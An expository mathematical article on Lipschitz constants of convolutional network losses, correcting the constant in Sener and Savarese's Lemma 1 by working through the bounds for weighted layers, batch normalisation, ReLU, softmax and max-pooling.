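# Lipschitz bounds for the loss of convolutional networks: how ReLU, max-pooling and softmax enter, and what the bound guarantees

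## The claim and the terms needed to read it

A function is Lipschitz continuous, or Lipschitz for short, if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. This is a stronger property than continuity because it limits how steep the function can be, as well as ruling out jumps.

In machine learning, a Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive a network is to changes in its input. A neural network that classifies photographs is a function from pixel values to class probabilities, and a small, well-chosen change to the pixels can make it pick the wrong class. If the network has a known Lipschitz constant, its output can change by at most that constant times the size of the change to the pixels.

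In Lemma 1 of *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) stated a Lipschitz constant for the convolutional network, a common kind of image classifier, together with the loss that scores its answers. The paper, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2018, is about choosing which images to label. The lemma is right that the loss of such a network is Lipschitz, but the constant needs correcting.

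### Lipschitz functions and their constants

Take f(x) = 3x + 1. Move x by 0.2 and f moves by 0.6, wherever x started. In general, a function of one variable is Lipschitz if there is a number K such that

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le K\,|x-y| \quad \text{for every pair } x, y.$$

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest K that satisfies the inequality, which is 3 for the function 3x + 1. Larger values such as 4 and 100 also satisfy it, but they are less informative upper bounds on the constant. For neural networks, usually only an upper bound is known. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that finding the smallest K is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, so no efficient method exists for the general case unless P = NP.

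Some functions have no K that works for every pair of points. The function x² rises by 1 between 0 and 1 and by 201 between 100 and 101, and it keeps getting steeper. Between −1 and 1, though, K = 2 is enough. This 2 is a local constant, valid only for pairs of points inside a stated region, whereas the 3 above is a global constant, valid for every pair. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) defines the local constant of a region as the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of points in it. The local constant never exceeds the global one. For an image classifier, the region might be a small ball around one photograph, where the network's output may change much more slowly than it does at its steepest point.

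An image is a long list of numbers, so a norm replaces the absolute value in |x − y|. The 2-norm of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or ordinary straight-line distance. The max norm is the largest absolute entry. A change of (3, 4) has 2-norm 5 and max norm 4. The gap can grow with the number of entries. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, and adding 0.01 to each is a change of 0.01 in the max norm but about 0.55 in the 2-norm. A Lipschitz constant is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norms are used for the input and the output.

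For a function with a derivative, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute slope. The sine function has slopes between −1 and 1, so its constant is 1. With many inputs and one output, the gradient (the list of slopes in each input direction) replaces the slope, and the constant in the 2-norm is the gradient's greatest length. This is because each small step along the straight line from x to y changes the output by at most the length of the gradient times the length of the step. The steps add up to the distance from x to y, so the total change is at most the gradient's greatest length times that distance.

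The Lipschitz constant also depends on the norm used to measure changes in the input. The function 3x₁ + 4x₂ has gradient (3, 4) everywhere. Its constant is 5 in the 2-norm and 7 in the max norm, where raising both inputs by 0.1 counts as a change of 0.1 and raises the output by 0.7.

When the function also has many outputs, the slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian, and the relevant size is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. In the 2-norm, this factor is the spectral norm. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) uses the norm of the Jacobian at a point as the local Lipschitz constant there, and the largest such norm over all points as the global constant.

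Many networks contain the function max(0, x), which has a corner at zero and no derivative there. The Lipschitz constant is still linked to slopes, because a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere (Rademacher's theorem), and Jordan and Dimakis proved that limits of nearby Jacobians can replace the missing derivatives at corners. Software can still compute the wrong slope at a corner. For example, if x is written as 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x), PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at zero, where the true slope is 1. Jordan and Dimakis showed that almost every choice of network weights avoids this error.

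### Why constants multiply

A network is a chain of simple functions, each taking the previous one's output as its input. Suppose f has constant $K_f$ and g has constant $K_g$. Then

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\| \le K_g\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|$$

$$\phantom{\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\|} \le K_g K_f\,\|x-y\|.$$

The first line applies the definition to g, the second applies it to f, and so g after f is Lipschitz with constant at most $K_g K_f$. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) derive their general bound for layered networks from this rule in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The rule requires the same norm for the output of f and the input of g, so we cannot simply multiply a constant for one layer in the max norm by a constant for the next in the 2-norm.

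Repeating the argument along the whole chain gives the product bound, an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant obtained by multiplying its layers' constants. Scaman and Virmaux trace the first such bound for neural networks to Szegedy and colleagues, who multiplied the spectral norms of the linear layers.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the true constant of the network. Let f(x) = max(0, x) and g(x) = max(0, −x), each with constant 1. The output of f is never negative, so g(f(x)) = 0 for every x. The true constant of the combined function is therefore 0, while the product is 1. The product overestimates in this way whenever the direction one layer stretches most is not the direction the next layer stretches most.

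### From image to loss

A convolutional classifier starts from the pixel values and passes them through a series of layers.

- A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image and takes a weighted sum of the values beneath it at each position.
- ReLU, the function max(0, x), replaces every negative value by zero.
- Max-pooling moves a small window across the result and keeps only the largest value in each window.
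- A fully connected layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of all its inputs.
- Softmax turns the final scores, one per class, into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total.
- The loss compares these probabilities with the correct label and returns one number, lower for a better answer.

A convolutional layer, like a fully connected one, multiplies its input by a matrix. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) describes how to write a convolution this way, by stacking the pixels into a single column. Both kinds of layer usually also add a constant, called the bias, to each output. The bias cancels when one subtracts the outputs for two images, so it doesn't affect the Lipschitz constant.

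Max-pooling, which keeps the largest entry in each window, is not linear. Pintore and Després use the example of a two-by-two window that moves one step at a time over a three-by-three grid, which gives four outputs. If the rows of the grid are (1, 5, 2), (0, 3, 4) and (7, 1, 6), the outputs are 5, 5, 7 and 6.

Logits are the scores that softmax converts into probabilities. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first class is correct, the label as a list of probabilities is (1, 0, 0). The loss in Lemma 1 is the 2-norm distance between the two lists, here about 0.42. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, here about 0.41. The two losses are close in this example, but the 2-norm loss can never exceed √2, while cross-entropy has no upper limit.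 Sener and Savarese ran their experiments with cross-entropy and acknowledged that their theory does not extend to it.

### Sensitivity to pixels and sensitivity to weights

The loss depends on both the image and the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. "The loss is Lipschitz" can therefore mean that, with the weights fixed, changing the image changes the loss by at most a constant times the size of the change, or that the same holds for changing the weights with the image fixed. Nair notes that research on how well a network will do on new data uses both properties.

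A small example from Scaman and Virmaux shows why one must choose which variables to hold fixed. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If both x and W can vary, the product behaves like x² above and has no global Lipschitz constant K. With W fixed, the layer is Lipschitz in x, and its constant is the spectral norm of W.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) contains a typical result about weights. For inputs between −1 and 1 and weights of bounded size, it limits how much a network's output can change when the weights change. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) contains another result of this kind. These results apply when someone trains a network further or alters its weights. Lemma 1 instead compares two images, using the same weights for both.

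### Lemma 1 and what it was for

People who train image classifiers often have far more images than labels, because a person must supply each label. Active learning means choosing which images in a large pool to label next. Older methods choose one image, retrain the model and choose again. Sener and Savarese argued that this does not suit convolutional networks, because one more image hardly changes the network and every round requires a full training run. They wanted to choose thousands of images at once.

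Nobody can compute the loss on an image without its label, but a Lipschitz constant K can be used to bound it. If an unlabelled image lies within distance δ of a labelled one, the two have the same correct label, and the network's loss on the labelled image is zero, then the loss on the unlabelled image is at most K times δ. It is therefore sensible to choose images for labelling so that every image in the pool has a labelled one nearby. The largest distance from any pool image to its nearest labelled image is called the covering radius, and minimising it is a standard optimisation problem, the k-center problem. Sener and Savarese built a theorem on this reasoning, with an extra term for neighbours whose labels differ. To apply it to convolutional networks, they first had to show that a K exists, which they try to do in Lemma 1.

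It concerns a network with $n_c$ convolutional layers, with ReLU and max-pooling, and $n_{fc}$ fully connected layers, which sorts images into C classes. The loss is the 2-norm distance between the softmax output and the label. According to the lemma, this loss is Lipschitz in the input "for fixed class probabilities and network parameters", with constant

$$\frac{\sqrt{C-1}}{C}\;\alpha^{\,n_c+n_{fc}}.$$

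Here α is the weight sum: take the absolute values of the weights coming into a neuron (one output of a convolutional or fully connected layer), add them up, and let α be the largest total anywhere in the network. "Fixed class probabilities" means that both images have the same label. Written out for two images x and x̃ with label y and weights w, the claim is

$$|\,l(x,y;w)-l(\tilde x,y;w)\,| \le \frac{\sqrt{C-1}}{C}\,\alpha^{\,n_c+n_{fc}}\,\|x-\tilde x\|_2 .$$

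The fraction in front is 0.3 for ten classes and about 0.1 for a hundred. The power of α affects the result far more. VGG-16, the network in Sener and Savarese's experiments, has sixteen layers with weights, so for ten classes the formula gives 0.3 if α is 1, about 19,700 if α is 2, and about 0.000005 if α is one half.

The proof has four steps.

1. *Softmax.* Sener and Savarese write down the Jacobian of softmax and bound its stretch by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. They take this norm to be largest when every class has probability 1/C, which gives √(C−1)/C.
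2. *Layers with weights.* Each output of a convolutional or fully connected layer is a weighted sum of inputs. Since the absolute weights in each sum total at most α, they conclude that the layer multiplies the 2-norm distance between two inputs by at most α.
3. *ReLU and max-pooling.* Replacing two numbers by zero wherever they are negative never moves them further apart. Max-pooling, they argue, acts like a convolution in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. They assign both a constant of 1.
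4. *The loss.* By the reverse triangle inequality, the distances from two points to a third differ by at most the distance between the two points. The loss is the distance from the softmax output to the label, so it changes by no more than the softmax output does.

Multiplying the constants gives the formula.

The qualitative claim holds because, for any fixed, finite weights, every layer in the chain has a finite Lipschitz constant, as do softmax and the 2-norm loss, and a composition of Lipschitz functions is itself Lipschitz. Pintore and Després likewise describe convolutional networks as globally Lipschitz by construction. But Luo and colleagues point out that standard self-attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind large language models, has no global constant over all possible inputs. Even for convolutional networks, the claim depends on the weights being fixed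 and finite. Sener and Savarese note that α is in general unbounded, so no single K covers all networks of a given shape, and each round of retraining produces a network with its own constant.

The formula for K needs correction in its steps for softmax, the weighted layers and max-pooling. Its softmax factor, √(C−1)/C, is too small when there are more than two classes, because Nair proved that the Lipschitz constant of softmax is exactly 1/2 for any number of classes. *Reducing the Long Tail Losses in Scientific Emulations with Active Learning* (Lim and Kasim, 2021) adapts the lemma to networks that imitate simulations in astrophysics and plasma physics. It removes softmax and changes the loss to a sum of absolute errors, but keeps one factor of α for each layer with weights, so its constant has the same problem with the weighted layers.

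## Bounding the convolutional and fully connected layers

Convolutional and fully connected layers both compute Wx + b, for some matrix W and bias b. Since the bias cancels, the layer stretches the difference between two inputs x and x̃ by the factor

$$\frac{\|W(x-\tilde x)\|}{\|x-\tilde x\|}.$$

The largest value of this factor is the operator norm of W, which is the layer's exact Lipschitz constant. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) shows how to compute it for three norms.

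- In the max norm, it is the largest row sum of W, counting absolute values. All the inputs can change by 1 at once, with signs that make every contribution to one output add up.
- In the 1-norm, which measures a change by the sum of its absolute entries, it is the largest column sum. The worst change puts everything on one input, and that input's column lists how far each output moves.
- In the 2-norm, it is the spectral norm, also known as the largest singular value.

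The function 3x₁ + 4x₂ is a layer with the single row (3, 4). These rules give it a Lipschitz constant of 7 in the max norm and 5 in the 2-norm, as before, and 4 in the 1-norm. Computing row and column sums takes one pass over the weights, while the spectral norm usually requires an iterative calculation.

### The weight sum belongs to the max norm

The weights coming into a neuron form one row of W, so the α of Lemma 1 is the largest row sum of W. It bounds how much a layer can amplify a change measured in the max norm, but Sener and Savarese use it in their proof as a bound for the 2-norm.

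The lemma's bound fails in the 2-norm for a layer that copies one input to 64 outputs. Each output has a single incoming weight of 1, so α = 1. If the input changes by 1, all 64 outputs change by 1. The output change is 1 in the max norm but √64 = 8 in the 2-norm, which is eight times the lemma's bound. No layer with 64 outputs can exceed the bound by a larger factor, because the 2-norm of 64 numbers is at most √64 times their max norm.

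Using α can also overestimate the spectral norm. For example, a layer that adds up 64 inputs has α = 64 but a spectral norm of 8.

The repair is to use the column sums as well:

$$\|W\|_2 \le \sqrt{\|W\|_\infty\,\|W\|_1},$$

where the two norms under the root are the largest row sum and the largest column sum. Nair proves a more general version on the way to the softmax constant. For the 2-norm the argument is short. The square of the spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, and no eigenvalue of a matrix can exceed its largest row sum. The largest row sum of a product is at most the product of the largest row sums, and the rows of Wᵀ are the columns of W.

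For the copying layer, the formula gives √(1 × 64) = 8, which is exact. Replacing α with √(αα′), where α′ is the largest sum of absolute weights leaving any neuron, corrects the lemma's step. The original step holds whenever α′ is no larger than α. Keeping α also works if changes are measured in the max norm throughout the network.

The repaired bound is safe but often loose, because it ignores the signs of the weights. Pintore and Després give the example of a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The absolute values in each row and column sum to 2, so the bound is 2, but the spectral norm is √2. If both rows were (1, 1), the spectral norm would be 2. Cancellation between positive and negative weights matters much more in large layers, which is a good reason to compute the spectral norm itself.

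### A convolution as a matrix

A convolution uses the same few weights at every position, so its matrix is mostly zeros, with the filter repeated along the diagonals. Take a signal of four numbers and the filter (1, 1, −1), which adds each entry to its left neighbour and subtracts its right neighbour. At the ends, the filter reaches past the signal. Zero padding supplies zeros there, while periodic padding wraps round to the other end. The matrices are

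$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\1&1&-1&0\\0&1&1&-1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&1\\1&1&-1&0\\0&1&1&-1\\-1&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with zero padding on the left and periodic padding on the right.

The absolute values of the weights in each row and column of C sum to 3, so the repaired bound is 3. C maps the signal (1, 0, −1, 0) to (1, 2, −1, −2), so its 2-norm grows from √2 to √10, a factor of √5, or about 2.24. No signal grows by a larger factor, so √5 is the spectral norm. To reach 3, the three terms would have to reinforce each other at every position, and the minus sign prevents that. The filter (1, 1, 1) reaches 3 on a constant signal.

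The 2-norm of the filter as a plain vector, √3 or about 1.73, is too small to be a bound. It measures how much the filter stretches a change to a single entry, but the filter's windows overlap, so changes to several entries can reinforce each other. Some earlier methods made a similar approximation, flattening a layer's filters into a small matrix and using its spectral norm. Gouk and colleagues compared this with the true value for randomly chosen single filters, and the two were very different every time.

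Each convolutional layer works on several grids of numbers, called channels. A colour photograph has three (red, green and blue), and later layers often have hundreds. If a layer reads 64 channels of 32 by 32 values and outputs 64 of the same size, its matrix is 65,536 by 65,536, with about 4.3 billion entries. With three-by-three filters, only 36,864 weights determine all of these entries.

The row and column sums are still easy to find. The row sum adds the absolute weights of all the filters that contribute to one output channel, and the column sum adds the absolute weights of all the filters applied to one input channel. With a single input channel and a single output channel, the two sums are equal, so the lemma's α is a valid bound. It may not be valid when several output channels depend on the same input channel. In the first layer of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, 64 output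 channels depend on three colour channels.

### Power iteration and the Fourier transform

Power iteration finds the spectral norm without writing out the matrix. It starts from a random input x and repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWx, rescaled to length 1. Each round magnifies the direction that W stretches most more than any other, so x turns towards it and the ratio ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ approaches the spectral norm. Gouk and colleagues point out that multiplying by W in a convolutional layer is a forward pass through the layer, and multiplying by Wᵀ is a transposed convolution, which deep-learning software already provides. The method therefore handles any padding and any stride (the number of positions the filter moves at each step).

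With periodic padding there is also an exact method. A convolution turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, rescaled and shifted. The scale factors are the singular values, and the largest of them is the spectral norm. If a wave advances by an angle θ from one entry to the next, the filter (1, 1, −1) multiplies its size by the square root of

$$|1+e^{i\theta}-e^{2i\theta}|^2 = 3-2\cos 2\theta .$$

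This has a maximum of 5 at θ = π/2, the frequency of a wave that repeats every four entries, so the spectral norm is √5, as before.

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, extended this to layers with many channels. At each frequency, the Fourier transforms of the filters form a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. Together, the singular values of these matrices are the singular values of the layer. The method can be written in two lines of Python. For m channels on an n by n grid, its running time grows as n²m²(m + log n), compared with n⁶m³ for a direct calculation on the full matrix. For the 64-channel layer above, the method takes about a million times less computation.

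*LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) finds the singular values using local Fourier analysis, a related method that also assumes periodic padding. Designers can make the calculation easier still by building the layer around its Fourier transform. In the simplest one-dimensional case in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026), the trainable parameters are the scale factors themselves, so the spectral norm is the largest of their absolute values.

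### Fast upper bounds

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, because the ratio ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ never exceeds that norm for any x. Stopping early therefore gives an underestimate, which cannot serve as a guaranteed upper bound. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, ran power iteration on random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices and found that full convergence sometimes took as many as 5,000 iterations.

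Their alternative, Gram iteration, approaches from above. It replaces W by WᵀW, then does the same to the result, and so on, which squares every singular value each time. At any stage one can take the Frobenius norm, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and undo the repeated squaring with a further root. Suppose that the singular values are 3 and 2. The first estimates are

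$$\sqrt{3^2+2^2}\approx 3.61,\quad \sqrt[4]{3^4+2^4}\approx 3.14,\quad \sqrt[8]{3^8+2^8}\approx 3.01 .$$

Every estimate is an upper bound because the sum includes the largest singular value. Gram iteration always converged in fewer than 15 rounds on the random matrices.

For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to the small matrices at each frequency. Bounding all the layers of VGG-16 took 0.10 seconds, against 525 seconds for the exact Fourier method and 0.64 seconds for 100 rounds of power iteration. The product of their bounds over the whole network matched the exact Fourier value and was 1.14 times the result from power iteration, which assumes zero padding.

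Other methods don't use the image size. *Fantastic Four* (2019) flattens the filters into a matrix in four different ways, takes the smallest of the four spectral norms, and multiplies it by the square root of the number of positions in the filter (by 3, for a three-by-three filter). This factor turns the flattening approximation into a true upper bound. For (1, 1, −1), the approximation is 1.73 and the bound is 3.

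*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) keeps the same factor but replaces the flattened matrix's norm with a smaller quantity, the tensor norm. This is the largest weighted sum of the filter's entries when the weights come from four unit vectors, one for each dimension of the filter (output channel, input channel, height and width). The paper proves that the true spectral norm lies between the tensor norm and the factor times the tensor norm.

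In practice this bound is much closer than that range suggests. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels and random three-by-three filters, the true norm was 49.35 and the bound was 51.51. The filter weights were drawn from a standard normal distribution, which gives an average row sum of about 460, so the repaired weight-sum bound would be at least nine times too large. On a trained ResNet18, the new bound was within 25% of the exact value for 18 of the 20 convolutional layers, and at most 82% above it for the other two. Using the bound to penalise large norms during training raised the time per pass through the data from 141.0 to 143.6 seconds.

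The two bounds that do not use the image size are guaranteed only if the norm in the formula is known exactly, but in practice a form of power iteration estimates that norm from below. For one layer of ResNet18, Delattre and colleagues obtained 2.03 with the *Fantastic Four* method, compared with their reference value of 2.05. Grishina and colleagues recommend several restarts to help their algorithm find the true maximum. Gram iteration is the better choice when a safety guarantee depends on the number.

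### Zero padding and stride

Most image classifiers use zero padding, for which the periodic calculation is only an approximation and can give a norm that is too small. For a signal of six entries and the filter (1, 1, −1), the spectral norm is 2.00 with periodic padding and 2.06 with zero padding. The periodic value is lower because the wave that the filter stretches most repeats every four entries, which does not divide evenly into six. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) states that the error of periodic approximations can be large for other kinds of convolution.

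According to *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020), the norm of the zero-padded convolution never exceeds the largest scale factor over all frequencies, including those not on the grid. For this filter, that bound is √5 for signals of any length.

Running the periodic calculation on a slightly larger grid also gives a valid bound. A zero-padded convolution equals a periodic convolution on a longer signal, with zeros in the extra places and the extra outputs discarded. Adding zeros leaves the 2-norm unchanged, and discarding outputs cannot increase it. For the six-entry signal, two extra places are enough, and the bound is 2.24.

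*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) gives two further solutions. The first multiplies the periodic bound by a correction factor, which is close to 1 when the image is much larger than the filter. The second applies Gram iteration directly to the zero-padded convolution by repeatedly convolving the filters with themselves. The second method converges to the exact norm, but the filters nearly double in width at each round, so memory use grows quickly.

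A layer with a stride of 2 computes every second output in each direction, so its matrix is the stride-1 matrix with some rows removed. Removing rows cannot raise the spectral norm, so the stride-1 value remains a valid bound. How much it overestimates the norm depends on the filter. On a long signal, the filter (1, 1, −1) has a norm of about 2.24 at both stride 1 and stride 2. At stride 3 the windows no longer overlap, and the norm falls to the filter's Euclidean norm, about 1.73.

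Grishina and colleagues account for stride by rearranging the layer into an equivalent one with stride 1, more input channels and smaller filters. The first layer of ResNet18 has a stride of 2 and a true norm of 8.2. Their bound for it is 14.9, while the *Fantastic Four* bound, which ignores the stride, is 28.9.

### Batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks also contain batch normalisation, which Lemma 1 leaves out. It standardises each channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, then applies a scale γ and a shift β learned in training. Once training is over, the network uses a stored mean μ and variance v, so for each channel the layer computes

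$$y=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}}\,(x-\mu)+\beta,$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With every quantity except x fixed, this is a linear layer with a bias. Its constant, in all three norms, is the largest absolute value of γ/√(v + ε) over the channels.

Merging this scaling into the preceding convolution can give a tighter bound than bounding the two separately. For example, if a convolution multiplies one channel by 0.1 and another by 1, and batch normalisation then multiplies them by 10 and 1, the separate constants are 1 and 10, with a product of 10. The merged layer leaves both channels unchanged, so its constant is 1. Limiting the convolution's norm alone does not limit the merged layer's norm, because batch normalisation can scale the output back up.

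During training, batch normalization computes the mean and variance from the current batch of images. The output for one image then depends on the other images in the batch, so the network is not a function of a single image and Lemma 1 does not apply. The layer is not linear either, because changing an image also changes the variance used to normalize it. If the values in a channel are nearly identical across the batch, the layer can stretch small differences by almost γ/√ε, which is about 316 for γ = 1 and the common setting ε = 0.00001. A Lipschitz bound for a trained classifier should therefore use the stored mean and variance.

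## Bounding ReLU and pooling

Lemma 1 assigns a Lipschitz constant of 1 to both ReLU and max-pooling. This is correct for ReLU, but for max-pooling in the 2-norm it holds only if the pooling windows do not overlap.

### ReLU

ReLU acts on each entry separately, so we can start with two numbers, a and b. If both are positive, ReLU leaves the distance between them unchanged. If neither is positive, both outputs are 0. If a is positive and b is not, the outputs differ by a, which is at most a − b. In every case,

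$$|\max(0,a)-\max(0,b)| \le |a-b|.$$

The 1-norm and the 2-norm belong to a family called the p-norms. To compute one, raise the absolute entries to the power p, add them up and take the p-th root. The max norm is the limit as p grows. Applying the inequality to every entry of two inputs x and x̃ gives

$$\Big(\sum_i |\max(0,x_i)-\max(0,\tilde x_i)|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \Big(\sum_i |x_i-\tilde x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

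so ReLU never increases a distance in any p-norm. Positive inputs pass through unchanged, so the constant is exactly 1. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove the same for any function that acts entry by entry: a bound that holds for single numbers also holds for whole vectors, in every p-norm.

Sener and Savarese use this inequality in their proof but print it with the sides swapped and with a in place of b in the second maximum: |a − b| ≤ |max(0, a) − max(0, a)|. The right-hand side is always 0, so the printed version is false unless a = b. This is a misprint, and their constant for ReLU is correct. The constant describes the worst case, and the actual change in output is often smaller because ReLU sets every negative input to 0.

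### Other activation functions

ReLU is an activation function, a nonlinear function that follows a network's weighted layers. If an activation function acts on each entry separately, its Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope. Luo and colleagues list these constants, which they also checked with a numerical search for the steepest slope.

| Activation | Formula | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
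| ReLU | max(0, x) | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | max(ax, x) | the larger of 1 and a |
| ELU | x if x > 0, otherwise a(eˣ − 1) | the larger of 1 and a |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | 1/4 |
| Tanh | tanh(x) | 1 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | 1 |
| Swish | x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | about 1.1 |
| GELU | xΦ(x) | about 1.13 |

In the last row, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The parameter a in leaky ReLU and ELU is usually less than 1, so their Lipschitz constants are 1 in practice.

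The sigmoid's slope is s(1 − s), where s is its output, and it reaches its maximum of 1/4 at s = 1/2. Scaman and Virmaux gave the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1, which Luo and colleagues corrected to 1/4. The value 1 is still a valid upper bound, but in a network with ten sigmoid layers it makes the product bound about a million times larger than necessary.

GELU and Swish are the only functions in the table that can increase the distance between two inputs with ordinary settings. Both resemble a smoothed ReLU. For positive inputs they lie below the line y = x and approach it as x grows, so their slope must exceed 1 somewhere. GELU is steepest at x = √2, where its slope is 1.13. Replacing ReLU with GELU after each of fifteen layers, with the same weights, would multiply the product bound by about 6.

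### Max-pooling

The bound for max-pooling follows from a fact about lists: the maxima of two lists differ by at most the largest difference between matching entries. Suppose that list u has the larger maximum and that it occurs at position j. The maximum of the other list, v, is at least $v_j$, so

$$\max u - \max v \le u_j - v_j \le \max_i |u_i - v_i|.$$

In the max norm, max-pooling has Lipschitz constant 1 for any window size and stride. Each output changes by no more than the largest change inside its window, which is no more than the largest change anywhere in the input. The lemma's steps for weighted layers, ReLU and max-pooling would all be correct in that norm.

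In the 2-norm, the changes in all the outputs add up, and one input entry can affect several of them. The squared change in each output is at most the sum of the squared changes inside its window. If no entry belongs to more than m windows, adding up over all the windows counts each entry at most m times:

$$\sum_{\text{windows}} (\text{output change})^2 \le \sum_{\text{windows}}\ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{window}} (x_i-\tilde x_i)^2 \le m\,\|x-\tilde x\|_2^2 .$$

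Taking square roots gives a bound of √m. Bartlett and colleagues prove the general version, in which the bound for the p-norm is m^(1/p). This bound is m for the 1-norm and falls towards 1, its value for the max norm, as p grows.

The constant √m is exact in the 2-norm. If every pixel of an image is 0 and one pixel that belongs to m windows is raised to 1, that pixel becomes the maximum of each of those windows, so m outputs rise from 0 to 1. The input changes by 1 and the output by √m. Applying ReLU before the pooling does not change this example, because all the values are zero or positive.

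In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) find m by counting how many window positions can cover the same pixel. For a window of width k that moves s pixels at a time, the count in each direction is k/s rounded up. For a two-dimensional image, m is the square of this count, provided the image is large enough to hold that many windows.

| Window | Stride | Most windows sharing a pixel (m) | Constant in the 2-norm |
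|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 × 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 × 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

VGG-16 uses two-by-two windows with a stride of 2, which don't overlap, so the lemma's constant for max-pooling is correct for that network. The constant is too small for AlexNet, which *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) gives as an example of overlapping windows. AlexNet has three pooling layers with three-by-three windows and a stride of 2. Each has a constant of 2, so together they contribute a factor of 8 to the product bound, where the lemma's formula has a factor of 1. ResNet18 has one such layer, which contributes a factor of 2.

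How much a max-pooling layer amplifies a change in its input depends on which entries are the maxima. Take the earlier grid with rows (1, 5, 2), (0, 3, 4) and (7, 1, 6), and a two-by-two window that moves one step at a time. The central 3 belongs to all four windows but is the maximum of none, so raising it to 4 changes nothing. The 5 in the top row is the maximum of two windows, so raising it to 6 changes the output by √2. If the centre were 7, it would be the maximum of all four windows (tied in one of them), and raising it to 8 would change the output by 2, the most that an input change of size 1 can change this layer's output.

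### Why max-pooling is not a convolution

The lemma's proof treats max-pooling as a convolution with a single weight of 1. But a convolution uses the same weights for every image and at every position, whereas in max-pooling the position of the 1 depends on the input.

When comparing two images, max-pooling may select different positions in the same window. If the window contains (1, 0) in one image and (0, 1) in the other, max-pooling takes the first entry from one and the second from the other. No single set of weights describes both choices, so the norm of a single convolution does not bound the difference between the outputs.

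Copying one entry from each window does not by itself make a layer Lipschitz. Suppose a layer kept the entry with the largest absolute value, along with its sign. It would map (1, −0.99) to 1 and (0.99, −1) to −1, so inputs that differ by only 0.01 in each entry would give outputs that differ by 2. The ratio of output difference to input difference grows without bound as such inputs move closer together, so the layer has no Lipschitz constant, even though it also gives one entry in each window a weight of 1. Max-pooling avoids such jumps because the old and new maxima are equal when one replaces the other.

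The position of the 1 can also differ between windows in the same image. Avant and Morgansen give an example with the seven numbers (1, 1, 4, 2, 3, 2, 1), a window of three and a stride of 2. The windows are (1, 1, 4), (4, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), so the outputs are 4, 4 and 3. The matrix that makes this selection is

$$M(x)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A real convolution with its single 1 in the third place would select the third, fifth and seventh numbers. It never selects the same number twice, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Max-pooling selects the 4 twice, so a small change to that entry appears in two outputs and grows by a factor of √2.

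The largest row sum of M(x) is 1 and the largest column sum is 2. The lemma's argument uses only the row sums, the same mistake as in its step for weighted layers. The repaired weight-sum bound, √(1 × 2), equals the spectral norm of M(x).

Avant and Morgansen repair the argument by following the straight line from one image to the other. The line splits into finitely many segments, and on each one the selected entries stay the same, so the layer acts as a single matrix M(x). Because max-pooling is continuous, the changes over the segments add up to the total change. The constant is therefore the largest possible spectral norm of M(x). Each row of M(x) has a single 1, so its spectral norm is the square root of the largest number of 1s in any column, and that number can be as high as m.

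### Conflicting values in the literature

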